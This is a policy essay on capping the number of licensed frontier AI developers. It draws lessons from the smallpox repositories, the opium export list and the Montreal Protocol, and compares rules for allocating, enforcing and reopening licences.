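Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the building. Governments were already reducing the number of laboratories that held the virus. There were 75 in 1975 and only two by 1984, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*.

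These two repositories, now at the VECTOR institute in Siberia and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, are still the only authorised ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) must approve all research on the live virus, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. The supervising committee has members from every WHO region (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). WHO inspects each repository every two years, most recently VECTOR in November 2025 (WHO, *Biosafety inspection reports*) and the CDC in spring 2026 (WHO 2026).

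WHO's member states never meant this arrangement to be permanent. In 1996 they recommended destroying the remaining smallpox virus on 30 June 1999, as *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* recounts, but they postponed this when the date came. In 2011 they repeated that the stocks should be destroyed, but only once essential research was complete, and they set no new date, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). In May 2024 they noted that the research had helped against mpox, a related disease, and should continue, according to WHO's *Progress reports*.

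The research condition is hard to satisfy because there is always another project. In 2018 most of the advisory committee thought scientists no longer needed live virus for new vaccine work, but most still wanted it for antiviral drugs, and the committee was divided over diagnostic tests. Years earlier, People's Health Movement had complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that research was growing, although a 2011 review had found the programme close to its end.

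Supporters and opponents of destroying the two remaining smallpox stocks both point to the risk of a new outbreak. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that hostile states or terrorists could use the stocks to justify weapons of their own. If the stocks were gone, any new case would also be evidence of a deliberate act. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argues that further study may need the intact virus and that modern laboratories could recreate smallpox anyway. Scientists have since made a related virus, horsepox, from synthetic DNA, which supports his second point and means that control of the two repositories no longer determines who could obtain smallpox.

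The arrangement has had two serious failures, both in countries that hold the virus legally. Soviet defectors said their government had developed smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the two authorised holders. In 2014, workers in an American government building found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus. Cutting the list from 75 laboratories to two almost certainly lowered the chance of an accident, but it could not ensure that the two holders behaved well or even knew what they had.

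Other countries receive research results and access to a vaccine reserve. WHO holds 2.8 million doses in Switzerland, and four countries have promised another 27 million. Together these are about 5% of the 600 to 700 million doses that WHO estimated were in global stockpiles, so most countries would depend on the few with their own stockpiles. No government has openly campaigned for a third repository, probably because the virus is dangerous to keep and brings in no money.

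The members could postpone destroying the virus each time by doing nothing, and the states that held it had the most influence in deciding whether the research was finished. A short list of AI developers would be at least as hard to end if it had no end date and continued until someone proved it was no longer necessary.

### Seven opium exporters

Medicines such as morphine come from the opium poppy, so governments have long tried to permit enough production for patients without supplying addicts. In June 1953, states meeting in New York signed a protocol that named seven countries allowed to produce opium for export: Bulgaria, Greece, India, Iran, the Soviet Union, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Members could import opium only from those seven. Other countries could still produce it for their own medical needs.

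The list went out of date almost immediately. Iran banned poppy growing in 1955 but stayed on the list. Afghanistan, which grew opium, tried to join in the mid-1950s but failed. It announced its own ban before the end of the decade and sought foreign aid to replace the crop. It much later became the world's largest illegal supplier, though war and poverty explain this far better than its absence from the list.

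Before the protocol could take effect, 25 states had to ratify it, including at least three of the named exporters and three of nine countries that manufactured the drugs. That took until March 1963. By then governments had negotiated its successor, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which took effect in December 1964. The closed list had been in force for only 21 months when the new treaty began to replace it.

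The Single Convention kept the privilege of established producers but added a rule for new exporters. Any country that had exported its own opium in the ten years before 1961 could continue to do so. A new exporter that wanted to sell up to five tonnes a year abroad had to notify an international board and describe its controls and expected customers. To export more, it had to apply to the UN's Economic and Social Council. Either body could recommend that the country not produce opium for export.

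Some countries did not need to apply, because chemists can also extract morphine from the dried poppy plant without producing opium first. Australia became one of the world's largest suppliers this way. The seven countries on the 1953 list had controlled only one method of production, and their competitors used another. Similarly, better algorithms and distillation could let developers without a license for large training runs compete with those that have one.

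### Later deadlines for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Unlike the other treaties, it gives late entrants the advantage. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its reductions by ten years. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. Under later amendments, rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions for essential uses.

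China and India stayed out at first, because extra time did not help them pay for new factories. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund, which has since received more than $4 billion.

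Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the world has eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect this undeclared violation by measuring the atmosphere, but a hidden training run leaves no such trace.

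Later deadlines would be a much riskier concession for AI. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the world's total emissions, so a few small users could continue for another decade without much harm. But if one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, giving late entrants extra years to train dangerous models would defeat the purpose of the limit. Financial help is easier to apply to AI, but it has to pay for a substitute. The fund could pay a refrigerator factory to switch to a chemical that did the same job. A country that gave up frontier training would need access to models it trusted, which is harder to buy.

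### How the five compare

| Agreement | Who chose the favoured group | Could the group change? | What other states received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | The five powers, largely according to existing fleets | Only if all five agreed | No benefits, but no limits on ships they built themselves |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Each state decides whether to open a facility | Yes, after notifying the OPCW | The same right |
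| Smallpox repositories | WHO and the two states that kept the virus | No entry rule | Research results and a vaccine reserve |
| 1953 Opium Protocol | Negotiators, who named existing producers | Only by changing the treaty | Permission to grow for their own needs |
| Montreal Protocol | A formula based on development and use per person | Yes, as countries' circumstances changed | Later deadlines and money for the favoured group |

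Nearly every state belongs to the two agreements with open rules, while the naval and opium lists both failed. Closed lists can last, though, as the smallpox list has for more than forty years with no way to join. How much other states want what the favoured states get may matter more than whether they can join. Few governments want smallpox or a nerve-agent plant, but Japan wanted battleships and Afghanistan wanted income from opium. Many governments would want an AI licence, so a limit on licences is more like the naval and opium lists.

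Five selected treaties are weak evidence for any general rule, and the successful ones had other advantages. Most armed forces had already lost interest in chemical weapons, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. The opium protocol had barely taken effect when another treaty replaced it, so its failure is little evidence of how states would have behaved under a closed list that lasted several decades.

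The compensation also had to match what each state was giving up. Japan accepted fewer ships in return for more distance from foreign bases, and India joined the Montreal Protocol when it could get help with the cost. By the 1930s, Japan's leaders wanted equal status and freedom to act in China, and an extra allowance of cruisers gave them neither. Similarly, a share of AI profits might satisfy a government worried about its economy, but not one afraid of its neighbour's army.

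The treaties also differ in how quickly members can revise them. The naval powers planned a conference eight years after their treaty took effect to consider new technology. The chemical weapons treaty's list went 22 years without a change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the deadlines for chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, and the result binds every member. An AI limit would need a revision process at least that fast. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, after eight years a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve as much as a run with about 6,600 times as much compute would today.

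## How licences could be shared out, justified and reopened

The older treaties suggest that states will accept unequal limits if they get something they want in return and can expect better terms later. A licensing authority could offer both and still fail if the states it turns away think it has no right to decide.

### What gives an authority the right to decide

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. An institution is legitimate in their sense if it has the right to make rules, whether or not people believe it does. They make this standard less demanding than justice because states disagree about what justice requires and the world can't become fairer without working institutions. By this standard, a licence list could be unfair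 in some ways and still deserve support.

One approach to legitimacy starts from the presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. It doesn't require every state's consent, since that would give dictatorships a veto. This test is awkward to apply to a licence list because the limit can't work without China's signature, yet under this test that signature would add nothing to the list's legitimacy, since China is not a democracy.

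Small democracies would have little choice about joining an AI treaty whose members refuse to sell chips to non-members, as under MIRI's agreement and MacAskill's plan. Buchanan and Keohane similarly point out that a weak state hardly joins the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would hurt it so much. A long list of signatures would therefore be poor evidence of support for the AI treaty. Parties could reaffirm it every few years, which Buchanan and Keohane mention as one possible way to test continuing consent, but this would only help if a state could decline without losing access to chips.

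Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states worried about domination generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than from their influence inside them. Without a limit, American and Chinese developers could train whatever they liked, and no outsider would have a right to inspect them. That is a good reason for an excluded state to prefer some limit to none, but it doesn't justify any particular list of licensed developers.

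An institution must also be minimally acceptable morally, meaning it must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Refusing someone a licence violates none of these. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution owes people something merely because it can provide it. But a licensing authority actively stops a country from building a model itself, so if the licensees then refuse to sell that country access to medical AI, the authority is partly responsible for the result.

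The next test is harder for a short list to pass. An institution's claim weakens if a feasible alternative would bring much greater benefits and wouldn't be too difficult or expensive to adopt. In Gan's model, a common pace for three laboratories lowers the risk much more than removing one of them does. If governments could enforce a common pace on every developer that qualifies, turning any of them away would be difficult to defend. The numerical limit passes this test only if the authority can't supervise more developers, or if each extra one adds enough danger, for instance from theft.

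An institution has integrity when its conduct matches its stated rules and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed its conditions for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. A licensing authority could similarly excuse a security failure at OpenAI that would disqualify a newcomer from Brazil.

The last requirement is accountability, but not every kind is enough. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to get information and to dispute who holds the institution to account and by what standard. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. An AI licensing authority would have a better reason for some secrecy, because published security plans would help thieves. It could still publish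 its test methods, its refusals and its reasons, and let inspectors from excluded states see some of what it withholds from the public.

An institution can fail one or two of these tests and remain legitimate if the alternatives are grim and it is able and willing to correct the fault. In an emergency, an authority could therefore quickly draw up a list from whichever companies were then at the frontier, but it would remain legitimate only while it was actually working on a better list.

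### Ten licences and five ways to share them

Suppose a treaty creates ten licences and gives them to states, which choose their own developers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, mostly from customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Dividing the licences in proportion to these shares would give the United States 7.2, China 1.0 and all other states together 1.8. Rounded to the nearest whole number, that is seven, one and two licences.

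Other measures give different results. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts the American share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). These figures may include a lot of computing besides AI. The table applies both sets of figures and compares the results with those of four other rules.

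| Rule | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current compute, Epoch AI's shares | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Current compute, Wu's shares | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Population | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Two for each UN regional group | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 6 to 10 |
| Auction | Probably most | Some, if Beijing helps to pay | Few |
| Safety test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |

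Allocating licences by **current compute** is the rule the United States would be most likely to agree to. It puts the licences where the chips are, and it gives governments a reason to declare all their hardware. But it rewards whoever bought the most before it began, and governments would rush to buy more if they expected the rule. It would also reward smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. China would have to declare those chips to get a licence for them, which would at least help the inspectors.

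The choice of measure would cause arguments too. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total performance because it relies more on weaker chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Counting chips instead of performance would raise its entitlement from 1.0 licences to 1.8. The shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, would entitle them to 7.5 and 1.5 licences, leaving them tied for another licence.

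The rounding method can matter even more. Many parliaments share out seats by the D'Hondt method, which favours the largest parties. Applied to Epoch AI's figures, it would give the United States nine licences and China one, unless some other country had more than 8% of the compute.

These shares also depend on where the chips are, not on who uses them. If the treaty licensed the largest owners instead, the list would start with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Oracle would get a licence, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, might not.

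Sharing out licences by **population** has the simplest moral argument. Everyone is exposed to the risk, so everyone should count equally in deciding who may create it. India and China, each with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get two licences apiece. The United States, with about 4%, would be due 0.4 of a licence and get none, so it would not agree. A licence is also of little use to a country without chips or researchers. If the treaty allowed it, many holders would rent their licences to American companies, and the rule would become a way of sharing income.

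**Equal shares for regions** would follow the United Nations, which elects many of its bodies from five regional groups. People in every part of the world would have a developer under a government other than that of the United States or China, which is much of what Kokotajlo wants from open entry. But the Asia-Pacific group, with more than half of the world's people, would get two licences, as would the Eastern European group, with about 4%. China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia would all compete for the same two licences.

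**An auction** raises money that the treaty could give to everyone else. If ten developers shared the $60 billion yearly profit in the earlier example, each licence would be worth up to $6 billion a year. Dividing the $60 billion equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person about $7, and India more than $10 billion in total. However, the highest bidder isn't necessarily careful, and a developer that has overpaid for its licence has a reason to spend less on safety.

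**A safety test** is the only one of the five rules connected to the limit's purpose, but nobody yet has a test that can certify a frontier model as safe. A test also doesn't produce a fixed number of winners. With ten licences, four go unused if only six applicants pass, and the authority needs another rule to reject four if fourteen pass. Ranking applicants by score would encourage them to train for the test. Today's leading companies would probably do well under this rule, because they can afford the largest safety teams and the most secure sites.

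A sensible authority would use a safety test to decide who may apply, and another rule to choose among those who pass. It could also combine rules, for example by sharing out seven licences according to Epoch AI's compute figures and keeping three for late entrants. The United States would then get five, China one and other states four. Most of the world would do better than under the pure compute rule, but China would surely refuse one licence to America's five. The two leading governments would more likely insist on near parity with each other and leave other states to bargain over the rest.

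### What other governments have asked for

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit that called for wider access to AI and warned against market concentration. The United States and Britain did not sign. That July the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance that centres on the United Nations and takes account of poorer countries' needs. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos that his government was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

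None of these statements concerned a cap on compute or a limit on the number of developers. They mostly asked for access and a voice, as did the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. If access is what these governments want, licensees could satisfy them without giving up any licences.

Governments may react more strongly to an actual ranking. Those that only ask for access today could object to a published list that left them out, as Poland did to the AI Diffusion Framework. Richer ones would probably try to negotiate exceptions, as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did for chips.

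Access alone may not be enough, even if the supplier never cuts it off. Abecassis and fellow researchers point out that a model reflects the values its developer chose, and that Meta's licence for its open Llama models prohibits most military uses.

### Promises that an outsider could enforce

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends giving countries outside a joint AGI project "major benefits and credible reassurances around their sovereignty". Making those reassurances credible would be hard. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, only members would vote on whether to enforce the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. If the United States broke that promise to Indonesia, Indonesia would have to rely on the other members to act, and the United States might hold enough votes to stop them.

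The table sets out what excluded states could receive and how they might hold the licensees to it.

| Offer | How a licensee could take it back | What would make it enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Cut off the service or hold back the best models | A sealed copy running on servers in the recipient's country |
| A share of revenue | Stop paying, or hide profits in another company | Payment in advance into a fund that recipients help to run |
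| Votes | Outvote the recipient | A right to block decisions that licensees need, such as renewals |
| Inspectors | Expel them | Licences that lapse if inspectors lose access |
| A seat in a pooled project | Exclude it from important decisions | Hardware in the member's country and a share of the approvals |

Money is the simplest of these to guarantee. Licensees could deposit a year's payments before they start training, and lose the deposit if they default. The two sides could share control of the fund, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund. Payments would work for governments mainly worried about falling behind economically, but would not reassure a government that fears an attack.

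Model access is harder to guarantee. A remote service can disappear within hours, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. A copy on local servers protects the recipient from a cut-off but gives thieves another target, so protecting ten countries this way could mean guarding ten more sites. A possible compromise is to put copies of somewhat older models abroad and sell remote access to the newest ones.

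Inspectors are probably the most worthwhile measure. An outsider's inspectors can't force a licensee to share anything, but the outsider keeps what they learn, and if the licensee expels them, everyone has a warning. Licensees would worry about spying, with some justification. They could rotate the inspectors or limit what each one sees, provided the inspectors could still count the chips and check how they were being used.

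The most powerful guarantee for excluded states would use operating licences built into the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that renewing these licences could require several parties' approval. They propose this as a way to stop states that leave the agreement, but excluded states could also hold some of the approvals and withhold them from a licensed developer that had stopped paying or cut off access. A block might require four states out of ten, so that no single government could shut down a data centre. Even then, the great powers would strongly resist giving smaller states this power, and the built-in licences wouldn't affect chips already sold.

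Without measures like these, enforcement depends on what each country already has to bargain with. The Netherlands can withhold chipmaking machines and South Korea can withhold memory, but Bangladesh and Nigeria have nothing comparable to withhold. A treaty could release an excluded state from its promise not to train if the licensees broke their promises, and international law already lets states suspend a treaty after a serious breach. Releasing India or France might worry the licensees, but releasing a state with no chips to train with would hardly matter. The countries that most need a written guarantee are generally least able to enforce it, so payment in advance is worth more to them than promises about the distant future.

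### When should the limit loosen?

Excluded states would also want to know how long the arrangement will last. Lennart Finke examines this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for an agreement that caps training compute. Finke considers when to raise the cap rather than when to admit more developers, but safer AI could justify either. Licensees would usually prefer a higher cap, because it lets them build better models, while excluded states would prefer more licences. If the entry rule doesn't settle this in advance, whoever has more influence will decide.

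Finke surveyed earlier treaties, from nuclear arms control to the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets specific conditions for ending completely. Most only set out how a state may leave. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit. In the table, accuracy is how well a condition tracks the actual risk, and sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves to the states that sign.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Sovereignty | Precedent |
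|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later agreement on conditions | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

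Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty. A fixed date is easy to check and has worked before, but it may arrive when AI is no safer. Developers could also spend the months before it preparing to train much larger models. Waiting for a period without incidents could instead keep the limit in place too long, because anyone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident. A developer with one of three licences might want to do this. If relaxation has to wait for a global project that includes a particular state, that state can delay it by staying out.

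Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but somebody has to judge it. A council of experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments it advises. Tests can also give a false sense of security. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total, but no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When anyone was free to try, several people did so within five days. A newcomer or an incumbent seeking renewal might pass a closed test of this kind.

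Finke therefore recommends deferring the decision. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This is a sensible way to start before anyone knows the right test. But if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, an unchanged cap would be 243 times looser after five years, so the parties would need to review it much sooner.

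Finke proposes letting states withdraw with four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This would let signatories respond if an outsider started to catch up, and Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no such outsider existed. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice and would require a departing state to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. Their version is safer, but it would take away most of an excluded state's leverage, because a government that left because the licensees had cheated it would still have to give up the means to respond.

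### Ways to keep the list open

The cap doesn't have to expire with the licences. Suppose each licence lasts five years and the parties can't agree on the next list. If the cap lapses too, the leading developers gain by blocking agreement. If the old licences continue, the licensees gain by doing nothing, as the two holders of smallpox have. A better default would keep the cap and reduce every licensee's limit, say from 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁶, until the parties agreed on a new list. Licensees would then have a reason to negotiate, although a state that wanted everyone to slow down could stall the talks to keep the lower limits in place.

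The interim terms of MacAskill's project are due to be replaced five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft treaty doesn't list the choice of experts among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably settle it with its simple majority. The draft also has no provision for the deadline passing without a new agreement. A fixed deadline is still better than a vague promise of later talks, but it would be stronger if the project's right to large training runs ended on that date.

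Another Forethought proposal would start the talks earlier. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short for negotiating who controls such a technology, though it might be enough to approve texts that governments had prepared beforehand. Forethought says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

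Published entry rules would help with the ordinary cases in between. They could state the required security level, the required tests and the application fee, and give the authority 90 days to answer. No reply shouldn't count as approval the way it did in MIRI's earlier draft treaty, because a backlog could then let through a dangerous run near the ceiling. If the authority missed the deadline, it could refund the fee and have an independent panel decide. Existing licensees should have no vote on applications.

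The authority could also reserve some licences for late entrants. Unused licences create no danger and give outsiders something to work towards. But if the conditions cost billions of dollars to meet, the reserved licences could go unused for years while the authority cited them as proof of fairness. To reduce this risk, the authority could use money from the other licences to help candidates build secure sites, and publish how close each candidate was to meeting the conditions.

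Rotating licences is less fair than it looks, because a developer that gives up its licence keeps its models, its staff's knowledge and its chips. By contrast, a country that leaves one of the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council after its two-year term loses the powers that came with it. If two of ten licences passed to new developers every year, 30 organisations would have trained near the ceiling after a decade, and each would probably still hold the weights. Rotation therefore limits how many developers train at once, but not how many places the weights could be stolen from.

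### Does each new licence defeat the purpose?

If licences are limited because more developers mean more danger, every developer admitted for fairness adds to that danger. How much it adds depends on how many developers there are already. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' racing model in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', going from three developers to four raises the risk from 33% to 50%, while going from ten to eleven raises it from 80% to 82%.

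These figures are only illustrations, but they make a limit of ten hard to defend. There is a safety argument for refusing a fourth developer, but it is much weaker for an eleventh when ten are already racing, and the fairness argument for admitting an eleventh applies equally to a twelfth. The eleventh matters more if accidents are independent. If each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the eleventh adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, nearly as much as the 1.9 points from the fourth. So a limit of around ten makes sense mainly for risks such as theft, which depend on the number of sites.

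An authority could let the number of licensed developers grow only as each one becomes safer. If the risks are independent, ten developers with a 2% risk each have a combined risk of about 18%, and so do twenty with a 1% risk each. Halving each developer's risk would then make room for ten more licences without raising the combined risk. Nobody can measure such a probability today. An authority could use rough substitutes, such as how often hired attackers succeed in stealing a model's weights, and would probably have to be conservative.

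Another way to make room for newcomers is to reduce the number of runs each developer may make. If ten developers may each make three runs a year near the ceiling, the total is 30 runs. Fifteen developers could share the same total at two runs each. Incumbents would resist this because they would lose runs to the newcomers, and there would still be five more sites to guard.

Late entrants could also join existing projects instead of founding new ones. If India bought into a licensed project, it would gain income and some control without adding a developer. Under Forethought's plan, any country may apply to buy shares. In Abecassis and colleagues' proposal, the European and Asian countries could admit others later. This is the most promising way to reduce the conflict, because more states could gain a stake without increasing the number of developers.

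A project with 40 governments would probably leak more and decide more slowly than one with nine, and new members would need enough power to make their stake worth having. Forethought describes its core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions". That might satisfy New Zealand, but India would probably want servers on its own territory, a share of the approvals needed to use the weights, and enough votes to block a change to the rules. Without these, it would have good reason to keep asking for its own licence.
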